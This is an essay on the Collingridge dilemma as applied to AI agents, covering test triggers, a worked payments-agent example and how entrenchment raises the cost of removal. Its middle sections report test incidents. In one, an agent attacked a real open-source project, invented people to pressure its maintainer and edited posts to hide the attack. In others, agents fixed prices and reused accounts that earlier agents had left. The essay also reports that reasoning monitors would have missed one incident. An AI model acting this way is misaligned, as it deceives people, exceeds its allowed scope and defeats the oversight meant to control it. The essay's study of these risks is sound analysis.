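# The Collingridge dilemma and AI agents: acting on risks that show only after wide adoption

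## The dilemma of control and how it applies to AI agents

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what harm it does, changing it has become difficult. David Collingridge, a researcher at Aston University's Technology Policy Unit, set out the argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. It is now a standard reference in technology assessment, the study of how new technologies affect society.

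The argument also applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools, for example to run code, send messages or change records. Developers and governments have plans for restricting AI systems that turn out to be dangerous, but some of those plans take effect only after real use has produced evidence of the danger. Meanwhile, organisations build the agents they use into how they work. If that happens faster than the evidence comes in, the restriction may be too disruptive to impose by the time the plan requires it.

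### Collingridge's argument

According to Collingridge, people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know that it does or will do harm and can still change it to prevent that harm. His dilemma is that these two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early in a technology's development, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (p. 19 of Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

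Collingridge's claim is more careful than many retellings of it. It requires only that early observers know too little to justify a restriction, not that they know nothing. He thought late control often fails, but calling it "costly and slow" allows that it can succeed when people accept the expense and delay. Both qualifications matter for AI, where early warnings are plentiful and the dispute is usually about whether they are good enough to act on.

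Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they had no way to foresee air pollution, the trouble with lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable resources or the effects on social life. Decades later those effects were obvious, but the car had become hard to change because so much else had developed around it.

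Collingridge never wrote his dilemma out in the form of a logical argument. Croy, a philosopher, did it for him in two versions. One concerns the age of the technology: either it is young and nobody knows what to change, so control is impossible, or it is mature and change is so expensive that control is not feasible. The other concerns what a would-be controller does, and it is the more useful of the two here, because waiting for evidence is something people choose to do. In paraphrase it runs:

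- People who try to control a technology either predict its consequences early or react to the consequences as they appear.
- If they predict, they fail, because predictions about new technologies are unreliable.
- If they react, they fail, because developed technologies are rigid.
- So they fail either way.

Collingridge called the two branches the "prediction horn" and the "control horn". "Early horn" and "late horn" are plainer names, since the branches differ in timing.

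The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. People who propose better forecasting are trying to reject the premise about prediction. Collingridge thought this was hopeless because people deciding about a new technology cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He worked instead on the difficulty of changing a technology once it is widely used, and advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. Croy objects that nobody can tell how much to sacrifice for correctability without some of the foresight Collingridge had ruled out.

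Croy argues that the dilemma's two branches don't cover every case, because most technologies fall somewhere in between, where people can predict some consequences to some degree. His example is the electric car in 1990, which was new but had consequences far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. AI agents resemble the electric car in part. An agent that pays bills is new, but accountants have dealt for centuries with fraud, double payment and clerks who exceed their authority. Some agent risks will therefore be easier to predict early than others.

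### From cars to agents

Writers on AI policy have readily adopted the dilemma. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, uses it to frame the question of when to act. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the problem worse, because developers keep deploying systems in high-stakes sectors and critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a bad consequence only after serious harm. Genus and Stirling would probably have mixed feelings about this, since they complain that the literature on responsible innovation cites the dilemma far more than it engages with Collingridge's reasoning, and that it invokes him most for the early horn, the shortage of information.

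The closest modern counterpart to Collingridge's dilemma is the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait leave society exposed to harm in the meantime. The two dilemmas overlap, but the evidence dilemma concerns the harm people suffer before anyone acts, whereas in Collingridge's, waiting also reduces the ability to act. A policy of waiting could therefore lead to little harm in the meantime and still leave nobody able to respond to what the wait revealed. Bengio and colleagues touch on this second problem when they observe that fixing AI systems after deployment disrupts operations.

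The differences between agents and chatbots make the dilemma more acute. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, stress that agents act with only limited human oversight and can plan and adapt over long sequences of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies the difference as agents' ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. Those connections let an agent do harm without a person in between, and someone has to undo them to remove the agent. The same document reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025 and continued to rise into 2026, as did their autonomy.

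### Triggers set on tests and triggers set on use

A trigger is a condition set in advance that, once met, starts a specified response, such as a safeguard, a restriction or a withdrawal. The best-known triggers in AI safety are "if-then commitments". For instance, a developer might promise to tighten security, limit deployment and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says such commitments settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. It also notes that published thresholds differ a good deal between developers, and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

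A usage signal is evidence from real deployment: how many organisations have adopted an agent, what permissions they have given it, and what incidents followed. A trigger can be based on usage signals or test results, but the timing differs. A trigger based on test results can fire before any customer has connected the agent to anything, when the response requires little more than delaying or narrowing the release. A trigger that depends on confirmed harm in use can fire only after that use has happened, and the more evidence it demands, the more use there will be by then. That use makes the response expensive, which is the late horn of the dilemma. However, triggers based on tests are only as good as the tests, and Bengio and colleagues find that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

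Some risks are fairly easy to sort by when to act on them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, want security measures to follow demonstrated capability, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. They would let policy on jobs and retraining follow observed effects such as displacement, but they add that governments must build the means to respond in advance, because doing so takes years. Similarly, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) prioritises both assessment before deployment and readiness to intervene afterwards for urgent risks whose consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse.

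Many agent risks fit neither group. An agent that sends money to the wrong account is far less dangerous than a pathogen, and few people would delay a release just because an agent might do this. But the damage can happen much faster than a shift in the labour market.

### A payments agent, from pilot to dependence

In this invented example, a manufacturer gives an AI agent the job of paying its suppliers. The firm receives 4,000 invoices a month. A clerk takes ten minutes to check and pay each one and works 140 hours a month, so the firm would need nearly five clerks to do the job.

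The pilot covers 40 long-standing suppliers. The agent matches each invoice to an order and drafts the payment, and a clerk approves every payment. In three months the agent makes two mistakes, and the clerk catches both. At this stage the firm could end the pilot in an afternoon by deleting the agent's login and handing the suppliers back to a clerk who still knows them.

The pilot has gone well, so by month six the agent handles every supplier and releases small payments without approval. By month twelve it also answers suppliers' emails and updates their bank details. Three of the five clerks have moved to other work. The purchasing department has negotiated discounts for payment within two days, a deadline that two clerks could not meet on their own. The auditors have started to rely on the agent's log. Each step was sensible when someone took it, but nobody at the firm ever decided to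 depend on the agent.

In month twenty a fault comes to light. Fraudsters have discovered that the agent accepts new bank details if the request quotes a genuine past invoice. The pilot was unlikely to expose this because the suppliers were trusted, a clerk read every payment and criminals had not yet taken an interest. The first theft does not expose it either, because a single misdirected payment looks like ordinary fraud. The pattern becomes clear only when the company that sells the agent compares a dozen cases from several customers.

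The firm now wants to switch the agent off, which would have taken an afternoon during the pilot. Its two remaining clerks can process about 1,700 of the 4,000 invoices, so about 2,300 go unpaid in the first month. The discounts lapse and a few suppliers hold back deliveries. Recruiting and training three clerks takes three months.

Instead of switching the agent off, the firm could remove only its permission to change bank details and give that task to a clerk, which would take a few hours a week. Collingridge used the term control cost for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proves mistaken. As the example shows, an agent's control cost depends on the fault. If the agent had been misjudging which invoices were genuine, there would have been no narrow permission to remove, and the firm would have faced the backlog.

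### The argument in four steps

With agents in place of cars, the dilemma becomes an argument about safety responses that wait for evidence from use:

1. Only wide use can confirm some of the risks that agents pose.
2. Wide use entrenches agents: other systems, people and rules adapt to them, so that changing an agent means changing those as well.
3. Entrenchment makes restriction costly and slow.
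4. So a response that waits for confirmation comes late, unless its trigger fires earlier or the integration stays reversible.

Integration here means the connections, instructions, permissions and working habits that tie an agent into an organisation's work. In the payments firm, it includes both the bank connection and the two-day discounts.

Premise 1 requires risks that depend on scale itself, such as fraudsters taking an interest in the payments agent only once enough firms were using it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) repeats a common but weaker claim about generative AI, that many risks become apparent only after wide deployment. A risk that people noticed late may have been one they could have found early. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial that illustrates this. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending business, which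 lost money at first. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A trial in one more office was enough to show that the earlier success did not carry over, and a developer can arrange such trials without a wide release.

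Premise 2 is a tendency and has exceptions. The manufacturer could have run every invoice through the agent without depending on it much if it had kept its five clerks in practice and turned down the two-day discounts. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* argues more generally that the dilemma grows out of human decisions and institutions and is not a fixed law, and notes that Collingridge himself did not think it insurmountable. Adoption can also stall. The Singapore Consensus reports that doubts about the reliability and security of agents have become a barrier to it. The difference between removing one permission and switching off the whole agent suggests that Premise 3 is a matter of degree.

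The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption about speed. Evidence of an agent's faults and dependence on the agent both grow with use, but the conclusion follows only if organisations come to rely on the agent before anyone learns what is wrong with it. If the company selling the payments agent had compared its fraud cases in month six, the manufacturer would still have had its clerks, and the only harm from waiting for evidence would have been the thefts themselves.

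Both exceptions in the conclusion have drawbacks. The manufacturer could have set a trigger that would come well before any confirmed fraud, such as a proposal to let the agent change bank details, but a trigger that early will sometimes hold back an agent that would have caused no trouble. Or it could have kept enough trained clerks to take the work back, but it would have had to keep paying their wages even if no fault ever appeared.

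## Which agent risks can be known before wide use

The first premise of the argument was that only wide use can confirm some agent risks. How many risks this covers depends on the conditions in which each one appears. Some faults appear as soon as a tester gives a model a hard enough task. Others appear only when agents work with real customers and real records, though a single office may be enough. The rest appear only when many agents are in use, or when people have worked with agents for a long time.

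### Risks that tests can reveal

Developers test a model before release and publish the results in a system card. These tests have already caught agents misbehaving. Anthropic cites two examples in a September 2026 assessment of its own security incidents. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing and rationalized it, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's running processes to look for users' passwords and keys.

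A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In 122 runs in July 2026, it set seven models to work on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

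In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. It tried a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

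In AISI's October follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its own work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these edits, the model usually agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it returned to the task, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 samples in 25. A tester who had only questioned the model would have been wrongly reassured. Ordinary use could hardly have produced this finding, which required repeating one situation many times with controlled changes to the information the model had.

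But the incident cannot show how often agents do such things in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

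The measured rates also vary widely with the scenario. In 100 simulated security challenges built by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, the newer Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's own tests, which included a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, those two newer models acted harmfully about 30% of the time. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

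Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. AISI's test preceded any known harm of this kind from customers' agents, but Anthropic reports that its own earlier audits, done before release, had not detected misalignment this severe.

### What small deployments add

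Some faults depend on the systems that a particular organisation connects to its agent, so a general test can easily miss them, but a single deployment can reveal them. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM. One had built an agent for IT work that the cybersecurity team flagged for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that holds everything else on a machine. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, cites worse cases, in which agents in production deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

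Small deployments can also expose errors that build up over a long task, which 19 of the 35 developers raised as a concern. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 67% of the time. A firm can discover this in a week by testing the agent on the firm's own 20-step tasks.

But a pilot mostly reveals the problems its organisers look for. Lee and colleagues found that developers prioritised risks that threatened performance, adoption or clients' needs, and paid less attention to effects such as job losses and lost privacy. The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked. Smaller firms may well look less carefully than IBM, which has an internal AI ethics board and its own governance software. The payments pilot in the previous section was also limited because criminals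 had no reason to attack it yet, which more care could not have changed.

### Risks that need scale

Agents can affect one another in ways that no one planned. In a small documented example from the AISI runs, agents took over accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Large-scale examples are still theoretical. Stein describes an "agent bank run", in which many financial agents withdraw money at once and leave a bank short of cash, even though each withdrawal might be sensible on its own. A test with ten agents could show that they react to each other's withdrawals, but not whether a real bank would survive a hundred thousand such agents. That depends on how many customers use them and how much money the agents control.

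Correlated failures are a separate risk that can arise even if agents never interact. Many agents run on the same underlying model, so a single bad update could make them all fail together. Stein classes harms from such large-scale deployment as mostly theoretical, but tests have shown that different models can share a flaw, which is one condition for correlated failures. In the simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, six of eight models, from two rival developers, at least occasionally tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

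Correlation also makes the record of past use misleading. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in any month, and the failures are independent, about ten firms suffer one every month and the problem is soon obvious. If one shared fault causes all the failures, the average number is the same, but all 1,000 firms suffer them in the same month, about once every 100 months. There is then an 89% chance of a full year without any failures, and people who wait for evidence from use would probably conclude after such a year that the agents were safe.

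Over-reliance means that people stop checking an agent's work, or lose the skill to do so. It depends more on how long people use an agent than on how many people use it, so researchers could observe it in a single office if they watched for long enough. Many agents have had little chance to cause it. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% of deployments were restrictive, typically allowing an agent no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

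AISI's own account documents a small case of over-reliance on agents. Its staff had judged open internet access acceptable when testing earlier models, and they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. They also had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave outsiders alone. Although their job is to distrust AI models, they had come to rely on the models behaving well. It is reasonable to expect over-reliance in ordinary workplaces too, but this case does not show how common it is.

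The first premise therefore applies to fewer risks than it might seem. Small tests can often reveal the mechanism behind a large-scale risk, such as agents reusing each other's accounts or several models sharing a fault, but they cannot show how large the eventual harm will be.

### Measuring exposure before harm

Even when nobody can observe a harm in advance, it may be possible to count the agents that could cause it. Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, did something close to this by counting agents' tools. Developers publish these tools in packages called servers, most of which follow the Model Context Protocol standard.

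Stein collected servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 from the code-sharing site GitHub and the server registry Smithery. Stein started with 73,338 candidates and removed duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and entries that were not working servers. The remaining 19,388 servers contained 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model on the type 81% of the time.

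Stein estimated use by matching 3,854 of the servers to monthly download figures. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% for servers from registered companies. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so users were choosing them disproportionately often.

These figures only roughly measure use. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so downloading a server with four reading tools and six writing tools adds six action uses, even if the user only ever reads. The data also leave out private tools and chatbots' built-in connections, and Stein warns that they may mostly reflect developers experimenting. The counting rule stayed the same throughout, so it is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise, but a change in how developers bundle their tools could explain part of it.

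The study measures exposure, which can be done before anyone loses money. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These counts don't show how many payments went wrong, but a financial regulator can use them to decide where to look. The data can also give regulators useful lead time. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did.

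The method works best for tools with a narrow purpose. The risk of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency is obvious, but a tool that controls a web browser could be used to read the news or to empty an account. General-purpose tools like this grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and Stein expects tool counts to become less informative if that continues. The counts would stop being useful if agents wrote their own tools as needed.

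### Why evidence of harm arrives late

Evidence of harm takes longer to obtain than evidence of exposure. The harm must first occur, and someone must notice it. Then the news must reach people who can act on it, and they must establish that the agent caused it.

An organisation can take months to notice an incident, even with complete records. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems during a security test that was supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic discovered this in August. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but had missed a set of tests that also turned out to be online. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. AISI was much quicker. Its staff spotted the unsanctioned actions in its test on 28 July, three days after they began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The agent's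 choice of route helped them, because the alert came from data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network that security teams watch for.

Reports are slow to reach the right people when victims do not know what caused the harm. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The systems' owners had little reason to suspect that the package came from a test at an AI company. In the payments example, a firm that loses money to a fraudster will call its bank, and the agent's vendor may hear nothing for months. Gardhouse and colleagues add that regulators rely on intermittent oversight, which does not equip them to monitor agents or intervene when necessary.

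Finding the cause of an incident can take the longest. When Anthropic disclosed three of its incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. Someone had left a connection open, and the models seemed to treat everything they attacked as simulated. By September, the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite strong evidence against it. The remedy depends on which account is right, because closing a connection does not correct a model's tendency to explain away evidence that its targets are real. That tendency can also defeat automated monitoring. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too would have concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated.

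Most organisations that use agents have fewer investigators than Anthropic and less access to the model. Eight of the developers Lee and colleagues interviewed said it was hard to reproduce what an agent had done, since it may choose different tools and steps in similar situations. A firm that cannot reproduce a failure will struggle to prove that the agent caused it.

### Objections from past experience and changing values

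One objection to the dilemma starts from Croy's point that people can often partly predict a technology's consequences. He argues that the best way to develop the technology depends on how well they can predict them. If they know nothing, they have no reason to prefer any option and might as well choose at random. With a little knowledge, they should try a variety of approaches, including some that are easy to correct. As their predictions improve, they can justify concentrating on particular approaches.

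Some things about the risks of agents are already known. Planting malicious code and inventing people to vouch for it are old tricks, and old defences stopped Mythos 5: a sceptical reviewer, and a member of the public who opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. Experts can also say something about AI risks in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds, and each expert could see the others' reasons and revise their ratings. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise beliefs, not real-world frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10%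 line. The survey can help somewhat in deciding what to study first, but it would be a poor basis for setting a precise trigger.

Past experience can also mislead. Open internet access seemed acceptable to AISI because of its experience with the previous generation of the same kind of model, an unusually close comparison. Croy's objection considerably weakens the dilemma's claim that effects are hard to predict early on when the risks are familiar ones, such as fraud. It helps much less where agents differ from what came before them, and people may not discover those differences until something goes wrong.

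A different objection is that a technology changes the values people use to evaluate it. By the time its effects are known, people may no longer hold the values they started with. The philosophers of technology Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek made this argument in a 2019 article, *Ethics from Within*. They studied online comments about Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera and display, to see how people worked out what privacy meant when anyone nearby might be filming.

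If they are right, waiting for evidence can change the standards used to judge it, a problem that Collingridge's version leaves out. In the payments firm, having a clerk approve every payment seemed prudent during the pilot. A year later it would probably have seemed a waste of time, and a theft that would have ended the pilot might have been accepted as a normal business loss. This could happen without anyone being dishonest. The firm could guard against it by writing down at the start what it would count as an unacceptable failure. But people sometimes change their standards for good reasons, and a manager who has watched an agent for a year may know better than the one who wrote the rule. The written standard is most useful as a record, so that anyone who relaxes it has to do so openly and explain why.

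Both acting early and waiting carry risks here, which is the "evidence dilemma" of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described in the previous section. Croy's objection suggests acting early on partial knowledge, at the risk of locking in a bad measure. Kudina and Verbeek's objection makes waiting look worse, since the people who eventually judge the harm may have grown used to it. Whether to act early or wait depends on the kind of risk. A pilot can show within weeks whether an agent will delete a folder, so there is little to gain from waiting for wide use. With a risk like an agent bank run, waiting means finding out through the disaster itself, and nobody yet knows how many agents it would take to cause one.

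Acting on exposure can avoid some of this. Stein's counts were part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers by agents. A regulator could introduce that rule once payment tools became common, before any bank had run short of cash. If the danger proved imaginary, the harm would be limited to some unnecessary approvals, provided the regulator was willing to drop the rule.

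## How agents become hard to remove

A rule that a person must approve large payments costs little to introduce while firms still employ people who approve payments. Once those people have moved to other work, firms have to hire to comply with the same rule. The argument's second premise was that wide use causes changes like this, and its third was that the changes make restriction costly and slow. How far either premise holds depends on what an organisation has changed around its agent, and on whether a restriction applies to one supplier or all of them.

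### Entrenchment and the hedging circle

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) explains Collingridge's account of entrenchment, in which technologies that have spread through society form a web of dependencies and then keep to their path like a train on a track. That comparison overstates how fixed they are. The manufacturer in the payments example could switch off its agent at any time if it accepted the backlog and the lost discounts.

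Dependence can also reinforce itself, in what Collingridge called the hedging circle. In his energy example, as Genus and Stirling describe it, planners fear a shortage, so they forecast high demand and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers use more because supply is plentiful, so demand rises and the forecast looks right. Because the planners think of error as supplying too little, expanding always seems safer to them.

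An agent can set off the same circle inside one firm. When each payment takes a clerk ten minutes, the purchasing department has a reason to place one large order a month. When an agent pays invoices for almost nothing, the department can split the order in two and hold less stock. The manufacturer's invoices would then rise from 4,000 a month to 8,000. Going back to manual payment would take nine or ten clerks, even though the firm buys no more than before.

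Collingridge also blamed competition and expert dogmatism. Rivals who all imagine the same future compete to reach it and stop looking at alternatives. Experts attached to an entrenched technology tend to be too optimistic about it, and they escape criticism when their work isn't independently checked. Genus and Stirling mention the "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Agents carry a similar risk because the people who know a deployment best have usually built or sold it. In *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, Lorica (2026) looks at agents in banks, utilities, manufacturers and retailers, and warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

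### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur modeled a related process mathematically in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one that may not be the best.

A simple version has two agent suppliers, A and B. Half of firms get 10 points more value from A, and the other half get 10 points more from B. Each existing customer adds 1 point to a product's value, because popular products attract more ready-made connections and people who know how to use them. Firms choose one at a time, in random order.

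At first every firm picks its favourite. But if A happens to get 11 customers ahead, even a firm that prefers B does better with A, since 11 points of popularity outweigh 10 points of preference. From then on every firm picks A. Until one supplier gets that far ahead, the lead moves up and down like the count of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses, so one of them is certain to get there eventually, after 121 firms on average.

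The model also shows why acting later requires a larger subsidy. When A is 11 customers ahead, a subsidy worth slightly more than 1 point is enough to make firms that prefer B choose it again. When A is 500 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 490 points. Arthur found that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change a locked-in path. He added that expectations can worsen the problem, since firms that expect A to win have a reason to choose it before it is ahead.

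This applies best to a choice between suppliers, but it can be extended to the choice between agents and people. As more firms use agents to pay invoices, software companies will design invoicing for agents and fewer people will train as accounts clerks, so payment by agent will improve while manual payment gets worse.

A critical account of path dependence, published on FindLaw, defines lock-in strictly as being stuck with something inferior despite knowing of a better alternative and being able to switch at little cost. An agent can be hard to remove without meeting that definition. The payments agent was probably the firm's best option until fraudsters found the fault, and switching then cost a lot.

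### Where dependence builds up

Vendor entrenchment is dependence on one supplier's model or product, which an organisation can reduce by switching to a rival's. Switching suppliers does not reduce category entrenchment, which is dependence on agents in general. Most organisations that use agents heavily will have some of both, at different layers.

| Layer | What the organisation must rebuild | Main kind of entrenchment |
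|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests of the agent's behaviour; instructions tuned to the old model | Vendor |
| Supplier | Security approval, billing and support | Vendor |
| Instructions and connectors | Written instructions, tool connections, access rights | Mostly vendor |
| Staff | Skills, and enough people to use them | Category |
| Certification and contracts | Approvals, audit methods, service promises | Both |
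| Customers and competitors | Prices and delivery times that others have come to expect | Category |

**Model.** Changing an agent's model is the easiest of these jobs, yet many firms put it off. In a survey of large companies by the investment firm a16z, reported by The Decoder, only 46% of OpenAI's customers used its latest models, while many companies stayed with older ones that "work well enough". They have some reason to be cautious, because two models from the same developer behaved very differently in the simulated security challenges described in the previous section. A firm therefore cannot assume that its tests of one model apply to the next.

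**Supplier.** A new supplier needs its own security review and contract, and staff have to learn its product. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that switching costs have grown for the uses that large companies adopted first, including general chatbots and customer support.

**Instructions and connectors.** In a *Fortune* commentary, *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, Messer (2026) expects lock-in to come mainly from the software around the model, and compares it with Oracle's databases. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, works with any supplier's product. Oracle added its own language, PL/SQL, and customers spent decades writing their business rules in it. To leave, they had to rewrite all of that code. An agent's instructions are usually in ordinary language, so they should move more easily than PL/SQL did, though someone still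 has to test them on the new model.

Some of the work at this layer survives the agent's removal. Lorica reports that the football club Tottenham Hotspur spent roughly two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before it launched a support agent. If the club dropped the agent, it would keep those records, and its staff would probably answer questions faster than they did before the consolidation. But when employees build agents for themselves, removing the agents can erase knowledge of how work gets done. At Grand Isle Shipyard, an operations executive with no IT background built about 20 agents for safety and compliance. If such a person leaves, the agents' instructions may be the only full description of the work.

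**Staff.** People keep skills by practising them, so staff may lose skills when an agent takes over their work. Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28% of patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22% in the three months after. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The tool was also not an agent, since it only marked images.

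An older experiment with pilots suggests which skills people lose first when they rely on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. If office work is similar, a clerk who returns to payments after a year away will remember how to enter a payment but may be worse at noticing that an invoice looks wrong, which the firm needs more because that is how it catches fraud.

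**Certification and contracts.** An auditor who approved a process that uses an agent must review it again if the firm removes the agent. Changing the agent can also require a new review. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. Contracts also make removal harder, because a firm that has promised customers an answer within the hour must still meet that deadline without its agent. The evidence is mostly the text of rules and contracts, and it is much less clear how long the delays would be in practice.

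The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) interviewed 100 businesses in early 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. Many of those using AI said their main reason was the need to stay competitive, and one called it "imperative to survival". They thought most businesses already used AI, but in DSIT's survey of 3,500 businesses, 16% did. This pressure depends on what firms believe about each other, much as in Arthur's point about expectations, so it can build well before most firms have adopted AI.

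At this layer, a ban on payment agents may be easier for a firm to bear if it applies to every firm. If the manufacturer alone gives up its agent, it loses its two-day discounts while its competitors keep theirs. Under a general ban, no firm can pay in two days, so suppliers will have to offer different terms.

### One supplier barred, then one permission barred

Suppose a regulator bars the company that sells the payments agent, but not its rivals. The manufacturer takes three weeks to choose a rival's agent, adapt the instructions, connect it to the bank and test it. Meanwhile, the manufacturer's two clerks pay what they can, and about 1,600 invoices pile up. The new agent clears them in a few days, and the manufacturer hires nobody.

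Now suppose that the regulator suspects fraudsters could fool any agent in the same way, and bars all agents from releasing payments. Agents may still match invoices to orders and draft the payments, so a clerk needs six minutes to check each one, instead of the ten a fully manual payment takes. But 4,000 invoices still take 400 hours a month, and the two clerks have 280. The firm falls behind by 1,200 invoices a month and cannot fix this by switching suppliers. After three months, when a third clerk has finished training, the backlog is 3,600. The three clerks can then clear 200 old invoices a month in their 20 spare hours, so catching up takes another year and a half unless the firm pays for overtime or temporary staff.

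Unpaid invoices pile up almost twice as fast under the supplier ban, but the disruption ends in three weeks, far sooner than under the permission ban. Hiring would probably take longer than the estimated three months, because every firm that let agents release payments would be looking for clerks at the same time. A supplier ban can also cause a rush if the barred company was large and its customers all turn to the same two or three rivals.

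The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026, which the next section covers, targeted a single supplier, but some safety problems will affect several suppliers at once. In the simulated challenges, models from rival developers shared a flaw. Changing supplier does little good if the new model has the same fault.

### How widely and how deeply firms use AI

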